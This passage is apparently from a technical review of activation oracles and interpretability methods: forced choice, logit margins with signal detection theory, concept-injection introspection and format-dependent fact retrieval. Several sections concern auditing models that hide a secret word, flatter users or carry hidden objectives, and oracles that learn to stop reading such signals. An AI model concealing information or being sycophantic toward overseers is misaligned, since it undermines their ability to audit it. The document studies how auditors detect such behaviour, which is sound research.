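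Forced choice also got some samples wrong that the oracle had answered correctly in free text. On Gemma-3-27B, recovering 32% of the errors should have raised accuracy to about 61%, but accuracy reached only 55%. The six-point gap means that forced choice lost about one in seven of the correct free-text answers. One possible reason is that forced choice scores the bare word as the whole answer, while the oracle may reach the word more easily after writing part of a sentence.

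The 6,000 samples are not fully independent, because each oracle examined only twenty target models. The words also differed greatly in difficulty. The most frequent of twenty free answers from the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". The size of the gain could change with another set of words, but the gain appeared on four oracles from two model families, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one oracle.

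### Words that the oracle ranks but does not write

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, also found information below the top answer. They used the same game with Qwen3-8B and five words, and trained some target models to refuse requests for the secret. They asked these models for a hint but wrote a neutral reply for them, such as "Okay, got it", and had the oracle read activations from that reply.

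For four of the five words, the oracle never named the secret. But "wave" had a median rank of 58 among the roughly 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary, compared with 293 when the same target models answered unrelated questions. For "leaf" the ranks were 230 and 2,513. Some of this rise may not depend on the particular secret, because the user asked for a secret word only in the first case, and that alone could make every ordinary noun more likely. Forced choice avoids this problem because a rise shared by all candidates leaves their order unchanged.

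Supplying candidates will not recover a word if the oracle has learned to suppress it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained additional oracles on activations from the target models, expecting that an oracle trained on the "leaf" model might become good at finding "leaf", but it became worse. When the target models were giving hints, the ordinary oracle named the secret 94% of the time on average, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

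The information seems to have survived inside these oracles. A linear probe on the late activations of the "leaf" oracle identified which of the five secrets the target model had with 93% accuracy, where chance was 20%. The probe may have learned to recognise individual target models instead of the words themselves, but either way the activations contained information that distinguished the targets. When the researchers applied the output layer to those activations, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 in the ordinary oracle. Forced choice also relies on output probabilities, so it could miss "leaf" even with the word on the list.

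### Walk or drive

Researchers can also put the options into the question. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Heejin Jo gave Qwen3-8B a problem in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

Jo tried three wordings of the question on runs that recommended walking, and they produced 2, 7 and 11 correct readings out of 16. The oracle received activations from eight tokens, starting where the recommendation appeared. The test was meant to be easy, because the oracle could have succeeded just by recovering the text.

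The activations were identical each time, so the score of 2 for the open question can't mean that they lacked the answer. In an earlier version of the test with the same open question, the oracle mostly replied that there was no answer. Jo concludes that researchers can't learn anything from a failed reading unless the same wording has already worked on a case with a known answer. Rewording the question without supplying options also helped. Asking about a recommendation instead of an answer raised the score to 7, and then naming walking and driving raised it to 11.

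One drawback of naming the options is that an oracle that has to answer "walk" or "drive" will usually give one of those answers even when the activations have nothing to do with either. To find out which answer it favors, Jo asked the same question about activations from eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy, arithmetic and recipes. Of 23 usable readings, 19 (83%) were "drive" and 4 were "walk".

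This default makes the 11 correct readings stronger evidence. The oracle output "walk" in 11 of the 16 runs (69%) where the model recommended walking and in 17% of the unrelated readings, so a "walk" reading was about four times as likely when the model had recommended walking. If the oracle had also output "walk" for 70% of readings about recipes, the 11 correct readings would be no evidence. A gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about once in 600 tries if all the readings were independent. They were not fully independent, because Jo took three readings from each unrelated prompt.

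A "drive" reading, by contrast, is very weak evidence. In six runs where the model recommended driving, the oracle answered "drive" three times, a lower rate than for unrelated text. An auditor who saw only those three correct answers might think the oracle had detected the recommendation, when it had probably given its default answer. In any forced format, the evidence is how far the oracle's answers shift from those it gives when there is nothing relevant to read. The balanced design of the twenty-word experiment controlled for this default, because a fixed preference could not raise accuracy above 5%. With two options and a few runs, the researcher has to measure the default separately.

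Jo then read activations from just before the recommendation, and the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six that ended with "drive". Jo tentatively suggests that the model leans towards walking from the start and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides this. The oracle gave the answer "walk" for 64 of 102 fragments that did not contain the word and for only 2 of 8 that did, so it was not simply copying it.

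This check does not exclude the possibility that the oracle answered the question itself. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always answers "walk" to the car-wash question. If it recovered the question from the activations, it could have answered "walk" without reading any decision by the target model. That would also explain its answers for the runs that ended with "drive". The unrelated prompts cannot rule this out because they do not contain the question. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one problem, so it is better evidence about the effect of wording than about when the model settles on an answer.

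### When the list leaves out the truth

Forced choice returns a candidate whatever the activations contain. Suppose the auditor in the invented example had left "moon" off her list, and "flame" had a probability of 0.5% while the other 18 words had 0.1% each. Forced choice would return "flame" with a share of 22%, more than four times an even share. In free text the oracle would still have written "secret", which is useless, but nobody would mistake it for the hidden word.

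The auditor could try to build the list by sampling many free answers from the oracle, then score every word that appears. In the experiment with secret words, this list would have missed the right word in about half of the cases, because none of the twenty sampled answers contained it. Scoring the whole vocabulary would include the right word, but for the models that refused to reveal "wave", dozens of other tokens would have ranked above it.

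A list of possible answers is easy to write when the hidden item is one of a few known words or a choice between walking and driving. But as Torrielli and colleagues point out, an auditor searching for a hidden objective starts without knowing what it is and without any examples to learn from. She may also describe the objective in words the oracle would be unlikely to use, and the right option could then score below a wrong one with more familiar wording. Forced choice only ranks the hypotheses she has already thought of.

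## The case for reading probabilities instead of replies

A yes/no question supplies both possible answers, but a model can still give the same one every time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Each problem listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

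Its logits did distinguish the two kinds of problem. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the problems by that margin gave an AUC of 0.887.

Every score fell on the same side of the threshold, so the model gave the same reply each time, and the replies didn't show its sensitivity. Forcing a choice between "yes" and "no" doesn't help, because the scores already compare those two answers. The alternative is to read the scores directly.

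### Signal detection theory

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from threshold in human judgement. The theory assumes that an observer receives some amount of evidence and says yes whenever the amount exceeds a cut-off. For a language model, the evidence can be the margin between two logits:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

A model that always picks the more probable word says yes whenever *m* is above zero.

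Suppose an auditor asks an activation oracle whether the target model is flattering the user. When there is no flattery, *m* follows a normal distribution with a mean of −4.00 and a standard deviation of 1. When there is, the mean is −2.65 and the standard deviation is the same. At those two averages, "yes" has about 2% and 7% of the probability that the two words share. The oracle almost never says yes, because even the higher average lies 2.65 standard deviations below zero. Moving the cut-off changes its accuracy without changing a single margin:

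| Cut-off | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.003% | 50.2% |
| −2.65 | 50.0% | 8.9% | 70.6% |
| −3.325 (midway) | 75.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| −4.00 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 70.6% |
| −6.00 | almost 100% | 97.7% | 51.1% |

The AUC is 0.83 in every row. If the auditor draws one margin from each distribution, the difference between them has a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of √2. The margin from the flattering case is therefore the higher one with probability

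$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.35}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.83$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

The theory's measure of sensitivity is *d′*, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion *c* measures how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, computes both from the hit rate *H* and the false-positive rate *F*, with *z* as the inverse of Φ:

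$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The value of *d′* is 1.35 in every row of the table, while *c* falls from 3.3 in the first row to −2.7 in the last. A positive *c* means a bias towards answering no. When the two distributions have the same spread, the best accuracy any cut-off can reach is Φ(*d′*/2), which is 75% here.

The logits are still needed, because these formulas use only replies and break down when a model gives the same reply to every question of one kind. With the cut-off at zero, 100 questions about flattering replies would most likely produce no yes, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually correct for this by nudging the rates away from 0 and 1, but the result then depends partly on the correction. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, every model scored 100% on one of the two kinds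 of item, which fixed the corrected hit rate at 0.997. Both *d′* and *c* then varied only with the false-positive rate, so neither could separate sensitivity from bias.

### Oracles that default to no

The invented oracle resembles the Qwen-based oracles that Bauer and colleagues studied, which tend to answer no whatever the question. In one task, the oracle had to judge from a model's activations during its reasoning whether the model was being sycophantic, meaning adjusting its answer to please the user. The original oracle had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.83. If its margins were roughly normal with equal spread, a better cut-off would have raised its accuracy to about 75%. Bauer and colleagues also found that rewording the question changes AUC much less than accuracy. However, a high AUC does not rule out text inversion.

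They offer the default no as an explanation for the poor sycophancy result in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. But that paper already reported AUCs, and the best was only 0.60, for activations from the model's whole reply. A default no could have lowered that figure if Jakkli and colleagues scored the written replies, but not if they used the margins. With written replies, each answer has only two possible scores, so AUC is the average of the hit rate and the share of false cases that get a no. An oracle that always says no would then have an AUC of 0.5. The test was also small, with ten prompts that hinted at the user's preference and ten that didn't. That gives a standard error of about 0.13, so chance could account for much of the difference between 0.60 and 0.83.

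### Moving the threshold

If the threshold explanation is right, moving the cut-off should repair the accuracy. Villuri and colleagues had built their problems from 30 logical structures, so they chose a cut-off using 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, close to the best possible accuracy of about 80% that signal detection theory predicts for an AUC of 0.887 (*d′* = 1.71). Putting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

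The researchers also changed the model's replies by changing the prompt instead of the cut-off. When they added four worked examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples therefore mainly removed the model's preference for yes and did little to improve its logic. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy reached 90%, higher than any cut-off on the original margins could give, so the reasoning seems to have added information.

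Across five models and 90 versions of the prompt, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. AUC varied much less. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers have called hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. A linear probe on the smallest model's activations had an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin. In an 8B model, the probe's AUC was 0.989, compared with 0.980 for the margin.

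Only part of this is knowledge of logic. A probe on activations from the conclusion without its premises still reached an AUC of 0.817, probably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. The cut-off also depended on the wording of the question. A cut-off from one wording gave between 63% and 75% accuracy on another wording whose average margin differed by two standard deviations.

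Some failures were unrelated to the threshold. In the 8B model, 113 of the 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, which reduced its accuracy to 85%, compared with 94% under forced choice between the two words. When a 4B model had to answer with the letter A or B instead, one ordering of the options produced an AUC of 0.03. No cut-off can correct this, because the margins separated the cases almost perfectly but in the wrong order.

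In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found margins that ranked texts in the wrong order in a more natural task. He asked six open-weight models, before and after their training as assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 combinations of model, training stage and type of text, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain this, because many of the margins were no better than chance at separating human from AI texts, and some were worse. For newspaper articles, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B had a *d′* of −1.01, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. Its margin usually favoured "AI" more strongly for an article by a human than for one by an AI.

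A threshold applies equally to all texts, so changing it can't reverse their order. Linear probes separated the same articles well, with a median *d′* of 2.66 across the models, so the information was in the activations. Relying on the output probabilities, however, would have been worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the signs of AI writing vary between types of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on newspaper articles and applied it to chat messages, the probe also tended to put them in the wrong order.

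*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured the two kinds of loss separately. For Qwen2-Audio on one dataset, applying a better decision rule to the same option logits raised the score by 0.197, and a further 0.060 could be recovered only from the activations. For Phi-4-MM on the same dataset, the figures were 0.075 and 0.368, so reading the logits would have recovered a much smaller share of the loss.

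Even measuring the margin requires choosing which tokens to count, because "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examined a test of whether models that read images claim to see objects that aren't there. For the model LLaVA-1.5, a score based on only two tokens inflated the share of yes answers on the adversarial questions to 76%. A margin can therefore disagree with the reply because the researcher left out the token the model used.

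### A signal that fades before the output

Information can also weaken inside the model before it reaches the output logits. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) observed this in the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using a stricter form of concept injection. In the original test from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the injection continued while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the concept vector only while the model processed the conversation's prewritten first exchange, then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

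The model had written nothing during the injection, so the concept could not be detected from its own earlier text. The injection was also off at the positions where the model read the question and answered. Any trace had to come from information stored while the model processed the first exchange, which transformers can use at later positions.

The researchers began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be yes. By default, it was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone reading sampled replies would need roughly 40,000 from each condition to detect that difference reliably. The researchers then added to the prompt a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of yes was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

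The document must have done more than shift a threshold. A threshold shift multiplies the odds of yes by the same factor in both conditions. The factor that raises 0.2% to 0.8% would raise 0.3% to about 1.2%, or perhaps 2% allowing for rounding, which is far below 39.9%. Some of the information evidently did not reach the output in the default condition, so even an exact reading of the final logits would have missed most of it.

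To see how the probability of "yes" changed across layers, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each one, adding up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and the Chinese word for it. They had injected the concept in layers 21 to 42. A difference between injected and ordinary trials appeared at about layer 48 and peaked near layer 60, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The difference then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

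*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the model denied detecting an injection, the ratio of yes to no in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials with no injection.

The result depended heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of document, including no document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of yes after an injection and the probability of no without one. It ranged from 42% to 84% across the prompts and was 50.1% for the accurate description with no document. The best prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" with a page of meaningless Latin filler. Telling the model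 falsely that the researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so the benefit did not come from a correct explanation.

The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. It lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because the false-positive rate rose to 97%. These figures imply that the model gave yes a probability of about 73% after an injection, less than without one. A researcher who developed the prompt on Qwen and then used it on Llama would have drawn the wrong conclusion from both the replies and the probabilities.

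In another test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, along with the option "no injection", and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between runs and applied the logit lens to the digits at layer 62. To score the result, they set aside the "no injection" option and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept *i* and the predicted concept *j*:

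$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's prediction is zero when the two are unrelated and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, when the prediction is always right. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about three. The accurate description of the experiment gave 0.61 bits without the explanatory document and 1.05 bits with it.

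The model identified some of the nine concepts far more reliably than others. Under the best prompt, it predicted "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". A preference for yes can't explain these results, because the answers were numbers. Under the prompt that gave 1.66 bits, asking which concept was present revealed information even though the yes/no question detected injections only at about the chance rate.

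### Where the default no comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the default no in Gemma3-27B to particular parts of the model. Macar and colleagues used transcoders, tools that break down the computation of an MLP into many features, each of which is active on certain kinds of text. For every feature they calculated how strongly it was pushing the reply towards "Yes" or "No":

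$$\text{score} = a\; w \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

Here *a* is the feature's activity, *w* is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and the two *u* vectors are the rows of the output matrix for "Yes" and "No". The 200 features with the most negative scores became candidates for what the paper calls gates. Many are active on text just before or within a negative answer. They tend to be most active when nobody has injected anything.

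The route from an injection to a yes runs as follows:

1. The researchers add a concept vector at layer 37.
2. "Evidence carrier" features become more active, mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite".
3. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of the gates, which lie mainly in layers 45 to 61.
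4. With less pressure towards "No", the model can report an injection.

To test this, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal activity. The model then reported an injection in 10.1% of trials, down from 39.5%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of them. Removing the features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

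The gates produce the default "no", but their activity also depends on whether there was an injection. They therefore carry evidence about the injection rather than acting only as a fixed threshold.

This ability seems to arise late in training. Macar and colleagues tested the published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from several training stages. The base model, which had only learned to continue text, often claimed to detect injections that had not happened. So did the next version, which had learned to imitate example replies. Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. At this stage, false positives fell to about 0%, while the model still noticed some real injections.

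Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Since it often gave both answers, a badly placed threshold for answering yes was not hiding an ability to tell the trials apart. Later training appears to have produced both that ability and the tendency to answer no by default.

The default "no" is still stricter than it needs to be. When Macar and colleagues weakened the assistant version's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A change in threshold alone could produce these numbers. The rates after the change give a *d′* of 1.8, and so do the earlier rates if the true false-positive rate was 0.1% instead of zero. The gates behaved the same way after the change, so the default "no" is not simply a form of refusal.

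Requiring a particular answer format can also suppress detection. One version of the prompt, which required a reply in the form "Detection: Yes/No", lowered the detection rate in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that detection is more robust in larger models, though the two models also come from different developers and had different training.

### Does an unspoken signal count as knowledge?

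An auditor only needs an activation oracle's outputs to depend on what the target model's activations contain. One could object that a model doesn't know something if it never says it, and that a small difference between logits is only a fact about the logits, but this matters little for auditing because the oracle doesn't need to know anything. In the flattery example, suppose that half of the target's replies are flattering and the margin on one of them is −2.65. The oracle answers no, but the chance that the reply is flattering is 71%.

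The objection is stronger for claims about what a model itself knows, and the answer depends on how close the signal is to the reply. In the logic problems, the margin comes from the same scores that determine the reply. After four worked examples from other logical structures, the model answered most problems correctly without any change to its weights. It seems the model could already tell many valid conclusions from invalid ones, whether by logic or by plausibility.

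A "yes" that appears at layer 60 and then disappears is weaker evidence. The last layers help produce the model's answer, and they may be correcting a false detection rather than suppressing a correct one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not identify which parts of the model weaken the signal. Their stronger evidence is that the explanatory document let much of the signal reach Qwen's output while raising false positives by only 0.6 points.

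Lederman and Mahowald raise a different doubt about the test with nine concepts. Injecting "death" makes the idea of death more active, so the model may favour that option without recognising that anyone put the idea there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Because the model answers with a number from a shuffled list, a simple tendency to write the word can't explain its choice, but the injected idea could still have persisted and influenced it. The test therefore shows that the model retained information about the concept, but not whether it noticed an injection.

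AUC also relies on margins from other cases whose true answers are known, which the model doesn't have when it answers a single question. A margin of −2.65 means little to an auditor until she knows that −4.00 is typical when there is no flattery. She can learn this by asking the same question, in the same words, about cases whose answers she already knows. Without such cases, she can still rank the replies by margin and check the highest ones by hand, but she can't tell how many of the replies are flattering.

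## The view that knowledge is tied to the format it was learned in

Supplying options or reading probabilities helps only if the model retrieves the relevant fact when it processes the question, and sometimes it may not. Naming Maria Silva's favourite sport and checking whether it is hockey may be separate skills. The clearest example is PersonaQA, where the biography models scored over 80% on open-ended questions and about 55% on yes/no questions.

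### PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 invent 100 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then shuffled each attribute among the people, so that Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like jollof rice. This stops a model from guessing the answers from the names.

Claude then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, with instructions to mention every attribute. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B to produce these texts in reply to a message containing only the person's name. Some interviews were in question-and-answer form, so the open-ended test questions resembled the training. The models were not similarly trained to judge whether a claim about a person was true.

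Someone who knew 80% of the facts and guessed the rest should score 90% on balanced yes/no questions, not 55%. If the models guessed on the fifth of the facts that they couldn't state, their accuracy *x* on the facts they could state follows from

$$0.8x + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

which gives *x* ≈ 56%. Being able to name the right sport hardly helped them judge whether it was hockey.

Activation oracles, which received activations from the fine-tuned models as those models read "My name is" and a person's name, showed a different pattern. On open-ended questions, the oracles for the three open models were right only about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies of the models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. But on yes/no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles scored higher than the fine-tuned models across several training settings.

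Each oracle started as a copy of the original model, which had not been trained on the biographies. Its advantage must therefore have come from the target model's activations, which already contained some information about the attributes when the model processed the name. The oracles had also been trained on yes/no questions. Oracles trained only on open-ended questions about system prompts did clearly worse on the yes/no version of PersonaQA, which suggests that the yes/no training helped.

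The Claude oracles were also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model's weights. On some tests, changing the rate moved the yes/no and open-ended scores in opposite directions. The target model was the same throughout, so neither score alone could measure how much information its activations contained.

### Three explanations for the gap

The models may have no way to check a claim. To answer "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", a model has to retrieve her sport and compare it with hockey before it writes its first word. Models in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) similarly could not classify a person's birth month as even or odd unless they first wrote out the month, and making the month easier to recall did not help.

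A default reply could also hide the knowledge, as it did for the logic problems that a small Qwen model always answered with "YES".

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. But a model can't get 80% of shuffled attributes right by luck, so the facts must be in its weights in some usable form. Perhaps the model retrieves a person's sport only when a question mentions sport, so the activations at the person's name contain little information about it. That would explain the oracles' low open-ended scores, but not the 55% on the yes/no question, which also mentions sport.

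The three explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | AUC on the yes/no questions | Yes/no practice on other people | More training on the same biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't check a claim | about 0.57 | large gain | little gain |
| A default reply hides the knowledge | up to 0.98 | large gain | little gain |
| The model stores the facts weakly | about 0.57 | little gain | large gain |

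An accuracy of 55% with a well-placed threshold corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. The AUC of 0.98 assumes that the model knows 80% of the facts and gives middling scores to claims about the rest. Only 4% of the pairs of true and false claims would then involve two unknown facts, and the model would rank half of those wrongly by chance.

Karvonen and colleagues reported accuracy but not AUC for the fine-tuned models, and no later study appears to have reported the AUC, which would decide the question. Torrielli and colleagues studied oracles' confidence in detail but excluded PersonaQA because it produced too few correct answers.

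### The reversal curse

In a better-known failure, called the reversal curse, a model also seems able to use a fact in only one direction. It may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to answer which band played its first gig there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a reversed question that the original fact answers. "Whose favourite sport is hockey?" would be a poor test of the biography models, because several people may have the same favourite sport.

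The cause seems to be the order of words in the training text. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models were almost equally accurate in both directions when the training data presented facts in both orders, so their failures did not come from misunderstanding inverse relations.

Much larger models still show the effect. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when they were open-ended, but not when they were multiple-choice. With reasoning, models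 recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, not storage. The multiple-choice result supports this less than it appears to, because once "Oasis" is listed as an option, the model can go from the band to the club, the direction it learned. It could therefore choose correctly without any link from the club to the band.

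By the same reasoning, the reversal curse can't explain the PersonaQA results. "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" puts the name before the sport, just as the training texts did, so the model could use the name-to-sport association it had learned. If it lacks anything, it is the ability to compare the sport it retrieves with the one in the question.

### Separating the fact from the form of the question

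Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, came closest to the missing test. They wanted to know whether a model that fails on a new question form has learned the fact weakly or has not learned to retrieve it that way. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, a small language model, and invented countries with invented capitals. Training had two stages:

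1. One copy of the model learned 1,000 capitals from plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same capitals from statements and four other forms, including a question and a line of dialogue.
2. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals, from identical plain statements.

When the researchers asked for the new capitals with "The capital of X is", both copies were right more than 99% of the time. With "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in training, the statement-only copy scored 0% and the other 97.7%. Both copies went through the same second stage, so the difference came from what they had learned before they saw these facts.

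Weak learning does not explain the failure, because the statement-only copy still scored 0% after four times as much training on the new facts. Practice on other facts helped, even when those facts were wrong. After a first stage that matched every country with another country's capital, average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms was 68%, compared with 1% after plain statements. It was 94% when the practice used currencies instead of capitals.

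Jang and colleagues also used a forced choice, ranking the correct capital against all 2,000 candidates. In the statement-only copy, the gap between the familiar form and the list form still grew towards 100 percentage points during training, so a preference for some stock reply doesn't explain the gap either. Supplying the options did not recover the answer, although the model could give it easily when the question ended in "is".

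The problem seems to lie in the activation just before the answer. When the researchers kept the list form but replaced that activation with the one from the plain statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. Replacing the activation at the country's name had no effect. The model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it from the state that the question's wording produced.

These results favour the view that models learn ways of retrieving facts separately from the facts themselves. They don't settle the PersonaQA case, because every form in the experiment required the model to write the capital rather than check one. The benefit of practice was also narrow. Accuracy rose only from 4% to 17% on "X's capital is", which shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practised forms. Practice with open-ended questions might therefore do little for yes/no questions.

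### Models that can check a fact before they can state it

Models can also show the opposite gap, confirming facts they can't yet state. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The training data contained ten paraphrased statements of each fact and no questions. All the models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them, and for a time they judged whether claims were true with accuracy well above chance while their open-ended accuracy was near zero.

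This seems to contradict PersonaQA, but the tests differ in at least three ways:

- Davidson and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write out the fact first and then compare it with the claim.
- Their false claims involved real things, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject that without knowing which invented disease the drug treats. In PersonaQA, a false claim may join a familiar person to an equally familiar sport, and the model has to know that the two don't belong together.
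- An open-ended answer required the model to spell a made-up name. "Hockey" is an ordinary word that the biography models already knew.

Checking was easier than in PersonaQA, and stating was harder. A model that recognised only whether it had seen two names together would do well at checking in this experiment.

Another result fits that explanation. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned a fact and trained them further on statements that gave a new answer. When asked open-ended questions, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both. An open-ended test alone would suggest that the old fact was gone, and a yes/no test of only the new fact would not show that the old one remained.

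The same gap appeared in GPT-5.4 on real facts. It was right 50% of the time when asked to give the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%. If it had judged correctly only the scores it could recall and guessed on the rest, it would have averaged 75%. Longer reasoning did not close the gap.

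### Training in several formats

Training can create or close a gap between a model's accuracy in different formats. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on questions from one subject area lowered its open-ended accuracy on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the result doesn't show that the model could still recognise the facts it no longer stated.

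Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, compared how well models answer questions about the same facts in different formats. They took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and had language models rewrite each as a true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended question. Each question had three wordings in every format, and a model counted as solving it in a format if it got at least two of the three right. The test questions did not appear in training in any format.

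The table gives the percentage of questions that GLM4-9B solved after different kinds of training. The two middle rows used the same number of training examples.

| Training | Multiple-choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open-ended | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple-choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Four formats for a random 30% of questions | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
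| Four formats for every question | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Extra multiple-choice practice mainly improved multiple-choice answers, while mixed practice improved every format. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. The share of questions it solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full mixed training, but only to 6.8% with multiple-choice practice alone.

Full mixed training narrowed the gap but did not close it. Of the questions GLM4-9B could answer in open-ended form, it also solved 45% in all the other formats before training and 57% after. GLM4-32B, a larger model from the same family, was more consistent even before extra training. It solved 26% of all questions in all four formats without the training and 31% with it.

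Because the test questions were new, the gains probably came from better use of the formats and not from learning the answers, as in the experiment with capitals. Accuracy can't rule out that part of the large true/false gain came from a better threshold. The gains were also smaller outside the researchers' own test. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, full mixed training raised open-ended accuracy by 1.2 points and true/false accuracy by 0.1.

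### Whether the best format depends on the task or the model

If models learn how to answer from their training text, the best format for each kind of task should depend on how such tasks appear in that text. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Models Know Models Best*, using 22 models and two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation.

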